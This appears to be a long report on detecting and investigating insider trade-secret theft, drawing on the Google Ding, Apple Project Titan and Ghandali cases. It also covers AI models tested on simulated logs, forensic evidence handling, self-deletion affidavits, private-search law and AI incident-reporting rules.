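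Flynt compared ten AI models on 51 simulated days of logs with three insiders: a careless employee, a disgruntled one and a malicious one. Models that made equally good final judgments differed about a hundredfold in how often they falsely flagged normal activity. He also found that a rule requiring two signals excluded the careless employee by design, because her only mistake was to leave a password or similar credential in her code. Three insiders are too few to rank the models reliably, since missing one changes a model's score a lot.

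Attacks are also far too common in simulated logs. They make up about a fifth of the 25 billion entries that Yu and colleagues generated and 3.6 percent of Flynt's records. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, reduced the share to 1 percent to make their data more realistic. A real security team probably has to find its thief among far more innocent activity, though these percentages can't be compared directly with five thieves among 100,000 employees because they count log entries, not people.

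Gelman and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 write the logs, then tested how well it and GPT-4o could find the threats in them. Claude did better on nearly every measure, especially false alarms, but it may have had an advantage because it had written the logs itself.

These simulations are also short. The two that Flynt and Yu and colleagues built cover less than two months, so neither can show whether software would connect uploads spread over a year, as Ding's were.

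### Objections to closer monitoring

The most direct objection to monitoring the whole staff is that, in the invented company, it puts about 1,000 innocent people under suspicion to catch four thieves. Defenders of monitoring reply that an alert is not an accusation, and that an analyst can dismiss most alerts without telling anyone or even seeing the employee's name. That is a good answer if the company erases the dismissed alerts. If managers can still look them up, an alert about an employee working late could count against her at her next promotion.

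A wrong alert can do more harm when the evidence looks strong. In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker tricks an employee over the phone and then logs in to the employee's account. The weaker models recognized the attack but misclassified the victim, whose name was on the login record. A hurried analyst could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to interview people before disciplining them.

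Privacy objections are strongest when software judges what employees say or feel. *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) explored whether language models could look for signs of insider risk in job-site reviews. Human and AI ratings of the reviews' sentiment differed widely in only 5 of 385 cases. But agreement that a review sounds angry doesn't show whether its writer has stolen anything, and many honest people dislike their employer. A careful thief can also hide his mood, as Flynt's malicious insider does by deliberately writing neutral messages. Software that looks for resentment would be more likely to flag the disgruntled colleague.

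File transfers are less personal than private complaints and more directly related to the offense. A company that monitors only file transfers misses some early warnings but doesn't have to read those complaints. Using simulated logs to develop the software, as Gelman and colleagues propose, protects employees' privacy only during research, because the finished software will still analyze real people's logs.

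Monitoring can also damage the trust it depends on. If employees see the badge reader mainly as an attendance check, some will help each other cheat it, as Ding's intern helped him, and the security team will get worse data. Restrictions on access from China apply to any employee who travels there, but they are likely to affect people with family in the country most, and those employees may feel that the company suspects them because of their origin.

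Some monitoring helps a company meet trade secret law's requirement that it take reasonable measures to protect its secrets. A company with no record of where its files went would also have a harder time proving a theft. But the law doesn't require exhaustive measures, so this is a weak argument for reading employees' messages.

A possible compromise is to record transfers widely but search a person's history only for a specific reason, such as a resignation or a tip. The Google case offers some support for this, because investigators found Ding's earlier uploads within a day once they had a reason to look. Critics can argue that companies should delete logs after a fixed period to avoid the temptation to use them for other purposes, but if Google had kept its logs for only a year, it would have erased the records of Ding's 2022 uploads before it looked for them.

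## Detection when an employee resigns: Apple's self-driving project

In April 2018 two engineers, Xiaolang Zhang and Weibao Wang, resigned from Apple's self-driving car project. A third, Jizhong Chen, joined the project in June and allegedly began photographing its documents almost immediately. Prosecutors later charged all three with trade secret theft (section 1832). Zhang pleaded guilty. Chen pleaded not guilty, and Wang left the country before he was charged, so the accounts below of what those two did are allegations.

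Apple had told the public almost nothing about the project, called Project Titan. In its indictment of Wang, the U.S. Department of Justice said Apple had cleared about 5,000 of its more than 135,000 employees to receive information about it. About 2,700, including Zhang and Wang, could open at least one of the project's confidential databases.

### Zhang's last weekend

Zhang designed and tested circuit boards that analyzed data from the car's sensors. He spent most of April 2018 on paternity leave and traveled to China with his family. On April 30 he told his supervisor that he was resigning to live closer to his sick mother in China. Later in the meeting he said he would work for XMotors, a Chinese electric-car company that was also developing self-driving technology. *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent Eric Proudfoot (2018), gives the fullest account of what followed.

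The supervisor found Zhang evasive and asked someone from product security to join them. Apple took back two iPhones and a MacBook and immediately cut off his access to its network and buildings. The next day one team began going through his history in the project's databases, while a security lawyer reviewed his movements on campus and asked for a forensic analysis of the returned devices.

Zhang generated 3,390 rows of logged activity in one database on April 28 and 29, compared with 1,484 from July 2017 through March 2018. That is roughly 300 times his usual daily rate. He generated 581 rows in another database on April 28 alone, nearly as many as in the previous month. Each row is a log entry, not a file, so these figures don't show how much he copied, but even simple anomaly-scoring software would probably have flagged that weekend. Proudfoot mentions no automatic alert, and Apple seems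 to have looked at the logs only because Zhang resigned.

Badge records and camera footage recorded Zhang's physical movements, which were not in the database logs. He was on campus at about 9:14 p.m. on Saturday, April 28, while still on leave. He went into the project's hardware and software labs and left within an hour, carrying a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

In an interview on May 2, Zhang at first denied coming to the campus during his leave or taking anything. When Apple's staff told him they knew about Saturday night, he admitted downloading files and sending them to his wife's laptop with AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless transfer. He also admitted taking two circuit boards and a Linux server before his leave began, saying he thought they might be useful in another job at Apple. If he was right about the timing, the equipment had been gone for about a month before Apple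 linked its absence to him.

Zhang agreed to let Apple search the laptop and returned in less than an hour with it, the server and the boards. Apple kept the laptop, which held a folder of about 40 gigabytes. Apple's forensic team later judged about 60 percent of the data on the laptop "highly problematic".

Proudfoot does not say when Apple referred the case to the FBI, but the FBI was involved by June 22, when a judge approved a search of Zhang's home and a warrant to seize the laptop from Apple. Agents searched the home on June 27 but did not arrest Zhang, who told them he had moved the files because he would have to return his work computer. On July 7 they learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to China for that day, and they arrested him at San Jose airport after he had passed through security.

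Prosecutors based the charge on only one file from the laptop, a 25-page set of drawings for a circuit board. A grand jury indicted Zhang on July 12, two days after his release on a $300,000 bond with GPS monitoring, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018). He first pleaded not guilty, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022) record that he pleaded guilty on August 22, 2022.

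On February 5, 2024, Judge Edward Davila sentenced Zhang to 120 days in prison and three years of supervised release and ordered him to pay $146,984 in restitution, according to the *Criminal Minutes* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The maximum prison term was ten years, and prosecutors had asked for one year, the Apple news site 9to5Mac reported. The judge also granted a government motion to reduce the sentence under a guideline for defendants who substantially help investigate or prosecute someone else. The minutes do not identify that person, and the court sealed the plea agreement.

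Zhang also had to forfeit confidential papers belonging to the chipmaker Marvell, where he had worked before Apple. Silicon UK's *Apple ‘Deeply Concerned’ Former Staff May Flee To China* reports that a prosecutor told the court agents searching his home had found a laptop at the bottom of a laundry hamper, and alleged that it contained trade secrets. Apple's review was thorough but covered only its own records and what Zhang chose to bring in. He had told Apple's investigators about his wife's laptop but not the one in the hamper.

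### Wang's exit interview

Wang, a software engineer, joined Apple in March 2016. On November 22, 2017, according to the indictment, he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars. He did not resign until April 3, 2018, and he stayed until April 16. He didn't mention the new employer in his resignation email or exit interview.

Apple identified Wang in or around May 2018, when it reviewed old access logs for the project's databases and saw that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at the company. Zhang's case had probably prompted Apple to check who else had recently left. Neither the indictment nor Proudfoot's affidavit connects the review with Zhang, but it covered the same project in the same month as his case, and agents searched both men's homes on the same day, June 27.

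Wang was at home in Mountain View during the search and told the agents he had no plans to travel. At about 8:34 p.m. he bought a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Guangzhou, and he was on board when the plane left at about 11:55 p.m.

Agents found large quantities of Apple's data, including the project's entire source code, on Wang's personal devices. Most of the files described in the charges were last opened after he left Apple, while he was working for the subsidiary. That suggests he was using them in his new job, though prosecutors did not describe him passing any of them to his employer.

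A grand jury indicted Wang on six counts on April 11, 2023. The indictment stayed secret until May 16, when prosecutors said he had fled the country, according to the Daily Journal's *Former Apple employee accused of trade secret theft flees to China* (2023). The five-year limit for bringing charges probably explains the April 11 date. The earliest theft charged for April 2018 took place on April 14, so prosecutors had three days left to charge it unless an extension applied.

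### Chen's photographs

Chen's case began on January 11, 2019, when another employee reported seeing him take photographs in a restricted work area. He used a wide-angle lens, according to CNN (2019). Chen, an electrical engineer, had been at Apple for about seven months.

Chen allowed Apple's security staff to search his personal computer, NBC Bay Area reported. They found thousands of confidential files, including manuals and schematics, and about a hundred photographs of the inside of an Apple building. He had also photographed his work computer's screen hundreds of times and backed up that computer to a personal hard drive, against company policy.

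Chen said the backup was an "insurance policy" in case Apple dismissed him, since the company had put him on a performance improvement plan in December. But some of the photographs dated from June, the month he started, according to AFP's *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019). Apple also learned that he had applied for a job with a Chinese company developing self-driving cars. He had not mentioned the application when questioned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Second Apple worker charged with stealing robocar data for Chinese firm* (2019), and had told Apple he was going to China to visit his sick father.

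According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2019), Apple suspended him and then contacted the FBI, and he was arrested on January 22, eleven days after the colleague's report. AFP reported that agents arrested him the day before his flight, but according to a Reuters summary in Nation News' *Apple fears former Chinese staff in lawsuit will flee country*, he was on his way to the airport.

The charge against Chen rested on two photographs. One showed an assembly drawing for a wire harness, the bundle of cables that connects a car's electrical parts. Chen had no trial date when Zhang pleaded guilty in August 2022, according to *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022). Chen's case was still pending five years after his arrest, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024).

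### A resignation, a log review and a colleague

| | Zhang | Wang | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set off the inquiry | Evasive answers when he resigned | A review of old database logs | A colleague's report |
| When Apple began looking | A day after he resigned | Weeks after he left | While he still worked there |
| What Apple checked | Database logs, badge scans, camera footage, returned devices, his wife's laptop | Database logs | His personal computer and phone |
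| First dated step by the authorities | Warrants, June 22, 2018 | Home search, June 27, 2018 | Criminal complaint, January 22, 2019 |
| Attempt to travel | Arrested at the airport, July 7, 2018 | Flew to China, June 27, 2018 | Arrested before his flight, January 2019 |
| Result | Guilty plea; 120 days in prison | Indicted in April 2023, after leaving the country | Not guilty plea; case pending in February 2024 |

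An exit review is a company's check of what a departing employee has recently opened, copied and kept. Zhang and Wang left the same project in the same month, but only Zhang's departure led to an immediate review. The reason seems to be that Zhang told his supervisor he was joining a competitor and was visibly uncomfortable, while Wang did not say where he was going and finished his notice period normally.

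A company that reviews departing employees only when they admit to joining a rival will mostly catch people who are honest or nervous. It could instead review every departing employee who had access to the most sensitive files. This looks manageable for Apple's project. If a tenth of the 2,700 people with database access left each year, the security team would have about five departures a week to review.

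Apple cut off Zhang's access within hours of his resignation but left Wang employed for another 13 days. Three of the six charges against Wang concern April 14 and 15, the last weekend before he left. If those are the dates of the downloads, cutting off all employees' access on the day they resign would have prevented the copying alleged in those charges. But the company would also lose two weeks of work from every honest employee who leaves, and projects would be harder to hand over. Apple could have kept Wang at work and limited his database access to what the handover required.

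Wang, like Linwei Ding at Google, may have begun copying long before the final weeks that a review would have covered. The indictment dates the theft of the source code to August 11, 2016, five months after he joined. It also says the code on his devices was the version from around the time he left, so he may have made a copy in 2016 and kept updating it for 20 months.

Neither kind of exit review would have helped detect Chen, because he had not resigned. CNN pointed out that photographing a screen leaves no record on the network, but a colleague in the same room can see it happen. The colleague's report also led Apple to the files on Chen's computer, which its software had apparently missed. Apple's secrecy training may have helped, because an employee who knows that photography breaks the rules is more likely to recognize it as a problem.

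But colleagues don't reliably notice or report theft. Chen's photographs went back to June, so he had been taking them for about seven months before anyone reported him. Nobody at work could have seen him photograph a laptop screen at home. Zhang told Apple's investigators that colleagues had shown him a proprietary chip when he visited the labs on the Saturday night, but Proudfoot mentions no report from any of them. They may not have known that he was on paternity leave, or they may have thought he came in because he missed his work.

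Reports also depend on whom people find suspicious. All three suspects were born in China, as were many innocent engineers in Silicon Valley. A company that encourages staff to report suspicious colleagues should ask about conduct, such as photographing a screen, and respond to each report by checking the records before drawing any conclusion about the person.

### Why Wang got away

Zhang could have left the country too. Agents searched his home on the same day as Wang's without arresting either man, and ten days later Zhang reached the departure area of an airport. Three things made his arrest easier.

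The evidence against Zhang was ready. Apple had held his wife's laptop since early May and had given the FBI sample files with technical descriptions, and Zhang had confessed to both Apple and the agents. Against Wang, Apple had logs of what he had opened, which could support a search. But the devices that showed what he had kept were in his home until June 27, and agents could hardly have examined them before his flight left that night.

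Agents also had more warning with Zhang. He bought his ticket at the last minute, but they learned of it in time to reach the airport, though Proudfoot does not explain how. According to the prosecutor Silicon UK quoted, Zhang's wife had told agents that he tried to flee to Canada when they searched his home, which would have been a good reason to keep watching him. Wang's departure may have been another. By July 7, agents had had ten days to find out that Wang had claimed to have no travel plans and then flown to China the same night.

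Chen had told Apple about his trip, so the authorities had even less to discover. Apple could give them both the evidence and his travel plans, and they acted before he left.

The third difference is that Wang was lucky to find a seat on a flight to China that evening. If the next flight had left in the morning, agents would have had another night to look at his devices or learn about the ticket. Ding could not have flown out that way, because agents took his passport when they searched his home.

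Once Wang was in China, American prosecutors had little chance of bringing him to trial. At a hearing about Zhang and Chen in December 2019, Marissa Harris, a prosecutor who later co-signed Wang's indictment, argued that extradition would be difficult if not impossible if either man fled to China. She also read a statement in which Apple expressed "deep concerns" that the two men would not see the case through. Wang had been gone for more than 17 months by then, but the public did not yet know about him.

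Zhang and Chen wanted to end the location monitoring required by their bail. Their lawyer argued that both had family reasons to visit China and had shown no sign of breaking their bail conditions, Nation News reported. That was a fair point about the two men, and Zhang did appear for his plea and sentencing. But a judge found it too risky to let one accused Apple engineer remove his tracking device, according to BloombergQuint's *Judge Says Accused Apple Secrets Thief Can’t Shed Ankle Bracelet*.

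### Whether Apple learned from the first case

Soon after Chen's arrest, RANE suggested that Apple had tightened its controls because of Zhang, and that this forced Chen to photograph his screen instead of downloading files. RANE offered this partly as a guess, noting that Apple might just have become more vigilant.

Chen began taking photographs in June 2018, before Zhang's arrest made the case public, so he could hardly have been reacting to news of it. Apple could have changed its systems in May, right after it interviewed Zhang, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

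Most of the controls described in the complaint against Chen also predated the Zhang case. Apple already restricted access to the databases and logged what employees did in them; it could not have reconstructed Zhang's last weekend otherwise. The project's in-person secrecy training, which 9to5Mac highlighted, existed by December 2015, when Zhang attended it. A writer at Fortune (2019) recognized secrecy measures in the complaint from earlier reporting on Apple. There is also no sign that Apple reduced the number of people who knew about the project. SiliconANGLE (2019) put the number at about 5,000 when Chen was arrested, the same as in April 2018.

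Chen also copied his entire work computer to a personal hard drive. Any controls Apple had introduced to prevent a repeat of Zhang's case did not stop him, and Apple discovered the copying only after a colleague reported something else.

There is better evidence that Apple learned to respond faster and to look at more people. The log review that identified Wang began within about a month of Zhang's resignation, probably because of it. Chen was arrested 11 days after a colleague's report, while in Zhang's case 52 days passed between the start of Apple's checks and the first known warrant. However, Chen's upcoming trip may explain some of the speed, and two cases are too few to establish a trend.

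The lessons Apple learned in 2018 may not have lasted or spread to its other teams. In October 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Apple's claims against the Chinese phone maker Oppo over an engineer who allegedly took Apple Watch secrets to the company, according to AppleInsider's *Oppo can't get accusations of Apple Watch trade secret theft dismissed* (2026). In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in July 2026, Apple alleges that Chang Liu, an engineer who left for OpenAI's hardware division that January, never returned his company laptop and that it could still open sensitive files, according to The News International's *3 things former engineer 'took' From Apple, per OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). If that is true, Apple failed to collect Liu's laptop and cut off his access, as it had done with Zhang on the day he resigned.

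## The company's own inquiry and the evidence it must keep

An alert or a colleague's report gives a company a suspect but rarely shows how much that person has taken. The security team has to find out while the evidence still exists, but many of the steps that protect the files, such as cutting off the suspect's access, also reveal the investigation to the suspect.

### Stopping the copying and saving the records

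A company usually restricts the suspect's access first, because a suspect who can still log in can copy more files and delete the traces of earlier copying. The restriction has to cover the suspect's devices as well as the network. Google cut off Linwei Ding's network access but left his laptop working overnight, which gave him time to delete his PDFs.

Quietly watching a suspected employee for a few days may show where the files are going, but the company risks losing secrets in the meantime. Samaneh Ghandali, a Google chip engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2026, allegedly made her last uploads on about July 25, 2023, two days before a Google investigator interviewed her. The U.S. Department of Justice says only that Google's alert came in July. If it came before July 12, Google left her access in place while she allegedly uploaded several of the documents named in the charges.

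The company next has to preserve its logs and other records, because companies delete old ones on a schedule, often starting with camera footage, which takes up so much space. An intern scanned Ding's badge three times, and Google reviewed the footage 21 to 25 days later. If Google had kept recordings for only two weeks, the footage of all three scans would have been gone.

Investigators should copy the whole log for the period, not just the entries that look incriminating, because a defense lawyer will ask what the rest contained. They should also note which time zone each system's clock used. A badge reader set to California time and a server set to universal time differ by eight hours in winter, which can make an honest employee appear to be in two places at once.

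A company that expects a lawsuit also has a legal duty to keep relevant records, including its own messages about the employee. If it deliberately lets them disappear, a federal judge can tell jurors to assume that the missing records would have hurt its case.

### Copies that can be checked

A forensic image of a suspect's laptop drive copies everything readable on it, including space marked as free but not yet overwritten, where deleted files may survive. Copying the folders captures only the files that are still visible. Starting a laptop alters files and dates, so the examiner usually connects the drive through a write blocker, which allows reading but prevents changes.

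Deleted files can be important evidence. When FBI agents searched Ghandali's home in 2024, they seized the work laptop of her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Prosecutors allege that it contained traces of at least eight Google documents once stored on it. Agents also recovered a deleted confidential document from her sister's phone. A company loses this kind of evidence if it wipes a returned laptop for the next employee. An image of an encrypted drive can also be unreadable if nobody has the key, and many solid-state drives clear deleted data automatically.

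To show that nobody has altered the image, the examiner computes its hash value, a short string that a mathematical function produces from the data. SHA-256, a common function, has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values, and changing one comma in a document produces a completely different one. If the image's hash at trial matches the one recorded on the day of copying, the data is almost certainly unchanged. Since 2017, federal evidence rules have let a qualified person certify such a copy in writing, so the company may not have to send a technician to testify.

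A matching hash proves only that the data has not changed since someone first computed the value. If a manager browsed the laptop for two days beforehand, the image will contain whatever he changed, and the hashes will still match. Hashes are also a poor way to find stolen documents that the thief has altered. The hashes of Ding's PDFs would not have matched those of Google's originals, and neither would the hash of a photograph of a screen. For Khosravi's work laptop, prosecutors cite file names that match Google's documents, which is weaker evidence than matching content because anyone can rename a file.

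The company also needs a chain of custody, a written record of who held each item, when, and what they did with it. Google locked Ding's laptop and collected it from his home six days later. No record can account for the laptop during those six days, but every later handover should have an entry, from the employee who took it away to the agent who finally received it.

A gap in the record does not usually keep evidence out of federal court, because judges tend to let jurors decide how much it matters. But because the company wants the employee convicted or sued, his lawyer can use the gap to suggest that someone there put the files on the laptop.

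The company can demand the return of only the equipment it owns. For a personal phone, a home computer or a private account, it needs the employee's consent or a court's help.

### Questioning the employee

The interview works best after investigators have read the logs. Apple's staff had read them before questioning Xiaolang Zhang in 2018, so they could challenge his denials. Google's investigator apparently knew only about the December upload when he called Ding, and Ding's explanation fitted that upload well enough.

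The order of the questions also matters. An interviewer who first asks "Which personal accounts have you used for work files?" reveals little and can check the answer against the logs. If the interviewer starts with "Why did you upload 66 files on December 2?", a suspect who took more can infer that the company may not have found the rest.

If a company lawyer conducts the interview, she should explain that she represents the company, not the employee, and that the company alone decides whether to pass on what he says. Otherwise he may later claim that he thought she was his lawyer and try to keep the conversation out of court.

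A private employer does not have to give the Miranda warnings that police must give before questioning someone in custody. FBI agents do have to give them, but those who questioned Ding did not. Eighteen officers and agents came to his home, broke down the door and handcuffed him, and two agents then questioned him in a car, where they held him for more than three hours. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded Ding's statements because he had not been given the warnings. The judge allowed the contents of Ding's devices as evidence, since Ding had given up the passwords voluntarily and knowing them was not in itself incriminating.

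The judge excluded what Ding told the FBI, but the ruling did not cover his conversation with Google. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors accused him of lying to an investigator about having Google documents on his personal computer. Given the ruling, that investigator was probably Google's.

### The self-deletion affidavit

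Companies use self-deletion affidavits because many employees who copy files to a private account are not stealing them. For example, an engineer might break a rule by emailing herself a design document to read on the train. Her employer wants the copy deleted, and a signed statement that she has deleted it can settle the matter in an afternoon, without a lawsuit or a search of her phone.

The statement may also be useful if it is false. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, and someone who has declared that he searched all his accounts will find it hard to claim he forgot about 1,000 files in one of them. The federal law against lying to FBI agents does not cover lying to an employer, so a false affidavit matters mainly as evidence of concealment.

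But by having the suspect sign the affidavit, the company is asking him to destroy some of the best evidence against him. The copies in a private account may show when he opened them, whether he shared them, and whether he edited them for a new employer. The company's own logs usually stop at the upload. If the company already expects to sue or make a referral, it should be trying to preserve those copies. The suspect could also say that he deleted the files because his employer told him to, which could weaken a later obstruction charge.

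Ding's affidavit of December 8, 2023, did not limit the leak, and it did little harm to the investigation only because he ignored it and kept the files. If he had done what he promised, FBI agents might have found an empty account the following January. Prosecutors would still have had Google's logs and the original documents, but they would have had more trouble proving which passages he had pasted into his notes.

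Ding also learned from the interview and the affidavit that Google had noticed something. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. The warning may have hurried him, though he had been raising money for a company in China for months and may have planned to leave anyway.

The false statement was useful evidence of what Ding knew, but not necessarily of another crime. Courthouse News reported that, at a hearing after the trial, Chhabria doubted that Ding committed a new theft when he later downloaded the files to his own computer, because he had already stolen them.

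Google's worst mistake was to treat Ding's signed statement as proof. It left his access in place for three weeks, when it could have suspended that access until someone compared the statement with the logs.

In a safer document, the employee would first list every device and account that held company files, agree not to alter or delete anything, and let an examiner copy the material. He would delete it only after that, with the examiner watching. This is much more intrusive, and an employee with something to hide may refuse and call a lawyer. A company could reasonably keep the simple affidavit for the engineer on the train and use the stricter version when chip designs or source code are involved.

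### Two sisters, two affidavits

On February 18, 2026, a federal grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali, and Khosravi, who lived together in San Jose. They are charged with conspiracy, 12 counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction. FBI agents arrested them the next day, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March, and a judge released all three on bond, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*. The details that follow are allegations.

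Samaneh Ghandali joined Google full-time in 2019 and moved to a chip security job in 2021. The files were about Tensor, the main processor in Google's Pixel phones. They included designs for its security and cryptography features, test materials, analyses of how someone might attack it, and training documents on its machine-learning accelerator.

Starting in August 2021, she sent more than 300 files to a messaging service that prosecutors call "Messenger 1". The service may be Telegram. Antena 3's *Trei ingineri din Silicon Valley sunt acuzați de furtul secretelor comerciale*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, says Google gave Telegram as an example of the platforms it monitors. She put the files in channels with names such as "Samaneh's Project" and "Soroor's Project".

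Soroor Ghandali interned at Google from March to June 2022 and sent more than 35 files to the same service. On April 10, someone opened one of that day's uploads on a laptop that prosecutors associate with her sister and Khosravi.

Google had turned Khosravi down after more than 40 applications. In April 2022 he started work at "Company 2", a San Diego chip company that Courthouse News indicates is Qualcomm. By May 6, his work laptop held a file with the same name as one of Google's secret documents.

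Google had its first chance to discover all this in June 2022, when its software detected that Soroor Ghandali had downloaded internal files to a personal USB drive. On about June 7, she signed an affidavit saying that she had searched everywhere and permanently deleted everything. She did not disclose the files she had sent to the messaging service. Prosecutors say that Google's systems logged transfers to such services, but they don't say when the logging began. If it had already begun, a search of the logs from her three months as an intern could have exposed the uploads. It might also have led investigators to the sister who had repeatedly recommended her for a job, and whom Google did not catch for another 13 months.

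In July 2023 Google's software detected Samaneh Ghandali's uploads, almost two years after the first one. An investigator interviewed her around July 27, and Google then revoked her access. In an affidavit signed on August 18, she admitted the uploads but denied sharing the files with anyone. The passages prosecutors quote from it mention a thorough search of her devices and accounts but not deletion.

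That same day, someone used the laptop linked to the couple to look up how to delete the messaging service and how long a phone company kept "messages to print out for court". Five days later, someone spent several hours opening Google documents on it. Someone also began using her phone to photograph Khosravi's work screen, taking about 20 pictures in two days. She had learned in the interview that Google could detect uploads, which may explain the switch to photographs.

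On the night of December 6, her phone was used to take about 24 more photographs of Company 2's material. The couple left for Iran the next day. While they were there, someone used her laptop to open at least 19 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, and Khosravi opened or downloaded other secrets belonging to his employer.

The U.S. Attorney's Office announced the case as one about transferring data to Iran. The specific acts that prosecutors say took place in Iran involve Company 2's documents, not Google's. Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage or allege that anyone gave files to the Iranian government.

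FBI agents searched the home on March 26, 2024. Besides the Google documents on the couple's laptop, they found an external hard drive in the bedroom closet. It held all four documents that prosecutors specifically accuse Soroor Ghandali of uploading in 2022, before she signed her affidavit. Another laptop contained more than 800 photographs of screens showing Google or Company 2 material.

| | Soroor Ghandali (alleged) | Samaneh Ghandali (alleged) | Linwei Ding |
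|---|---|---|---|
| Date of affidavit | June 7, 2022 | August 18, 2023 | December 8, 2023 |
| What Google had detected | Download to a USB drive | Uploads to a messaging service | Upload to a private account |
| What the employee declared | Had destroyed all copies | Had shared nothing | Had destroyed all copies |
| Access to Google afterward | Internship already over | Revoked and never restored | Kept for three weeks |
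| Time until the FBI's home search | 658 days | 221 days | 29 days |
| What agents found | Google documents on her new work laptop | Google documents on a laptop and a hard drive | More than 1,000 files in his first account |

Google handled Samaneh Ghandali's case better than Ding's less than four months later. It kept her locked out after she signed, and it dismissed her in September. But cutting off her access could not recover the copies at home, and prosecutors say the three defendants destroyed or concealed messages and documents between August and December. Their phones had partly matching gaps in their messages to one another over the same months. The obstruction charge carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for each theft count.

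The defense may argue that deleting Google's files was what an employer would want, but that would be a poor explanation for asking how long a phone company keeps messages for court, or for the missing family messages.

Google's inquiry also did little to protect the other companies. Khosravi stayed at Company 2 until August 2025, 17 months after the FBI search. Samaneh Ghandali started a security research job at a third chip company in May 2024, less than two months after agents seized her devices. Prosecutors do not say when either company learned of the investigation. The FBI may have wanted to keep it quiet, or Google may have been wary of accusing a former employee of an unproven crime.

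### When a private search becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not apply to a company acting on its own initiative, so prosecutors can generally use what an employer finds, even if they would have needed a warrant to look for it themselves.

The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder inside a tube and called federal drug agents. The agents took out the bags and tested the powder without a warrant. The Court held that they could look again at what the employees had already found, because nobody could still expect it to remain private. The chemical test went slightly beyond the employees' search, but the Court allowed it because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

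Agents generally need a warrant to look at more than the private searcher did. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake, and its employees opened them and read the labels. FBI agents then watched the films without a warrant, and the Supreme Court overturned the convictions. By the same logic, if a company's examiner opens one folder on an employee's personal laptop, agents should not assume they can open another without a warrant.

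When software does the searching, it is harder to tell what an agent may open without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson*, Google's software used hash values to match four email attachments with known images of child sexual abuse, and an agent opened them without a warrant. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California allowed the evidence in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Suppress*. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2021 because no Google employee had looked at the attachments before the agent did. A company that refers a case should therefore tell the FBI which files a person has opened and which only software has flagged.

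A company's search can also count as a government search from the start. Courts in the Ninth Circuit ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help law enforcement or to serve its own purposes. A company that checks its logs to find out what it has lost is acting for itself, even if it later gives the results to the FBI. If an FBI agent asks the company's security chief to copy an employee's personal phone during an interview, the chief is probably acting for the government, and the employee can ask a judge to exclude whatever was on the phone.

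The risk is smaller for the company's own equipment. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), staff at a Montana company entered an employee's office at night and copied his work computer's hard drive, apparently because an FBI agent had asked them to. The Ninth Circuit treated this as a government search but still allowed the evidence, because the employer could consent to a search of a computer it owned. An employer cannot consent to a search of an engineer's home laptop or private account.

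Google and Apple both seem to have respected that limit. Google hosted Ding's private accounts, but the U.S. Department of Justice describes the company searching only his network history. The FBI obtained a warrant for the accounts' contents. With Zhang's consent, Apple searched his wife's laptop, and agents later obtained a warrant to take it from Apple. Because of the warrants, it mattered less which files each company had already opened.

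Interviews raise a similar problem. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that the government had effectively outsourced its investigation of a Deutsche Bank trader to the bank, which could have fired him if he refused to answer its lawyers' questions. She treated his answers as compelled by the government, but he got no remedy because prosecutors had not used them against him.

The date of Google's referral therefore matters in the Ghandali case. Antena 3 reported that, according to a Google spokesman, the company alerted law enforcement immediately after discovering the incident, but prosecutors give no date. If Google called the FBI in July 2023, agents could have known about the investigation before Samaneh Ghandali signed her affidavit on August 18. Nothing public suggests agents helped write the affidavit or told Google what to ask. If her lawyers raise the question, Google will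 need records of when it first spoke to an agent, who ordered each later step, and why.

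## Whether and when to call the FBI

A company lawyer who learns that an engineer has copied design files must decide whether to involve the FBI, often within days and before anyone knows how much the engineer took. No general federal law requires victims of trade secret theft to report it. Newer rules for advanced AI require developers to report some incidents, but they would probably not have covered any of the thefts at Google and Apple, even if they had been in force at the time.

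### Reporting duties for AI developers

The closest rules are *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The two state laws apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a general-purpose model. The European code applies only to developers that sign it, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York column below follows the Assembly's version of the amended law.

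| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a theft of model weights triggers a report | Death or bodily injury results | Death or bodily injury results | It amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach; nobody has to be hurt |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Five days after the company learns that its model was involved |
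| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

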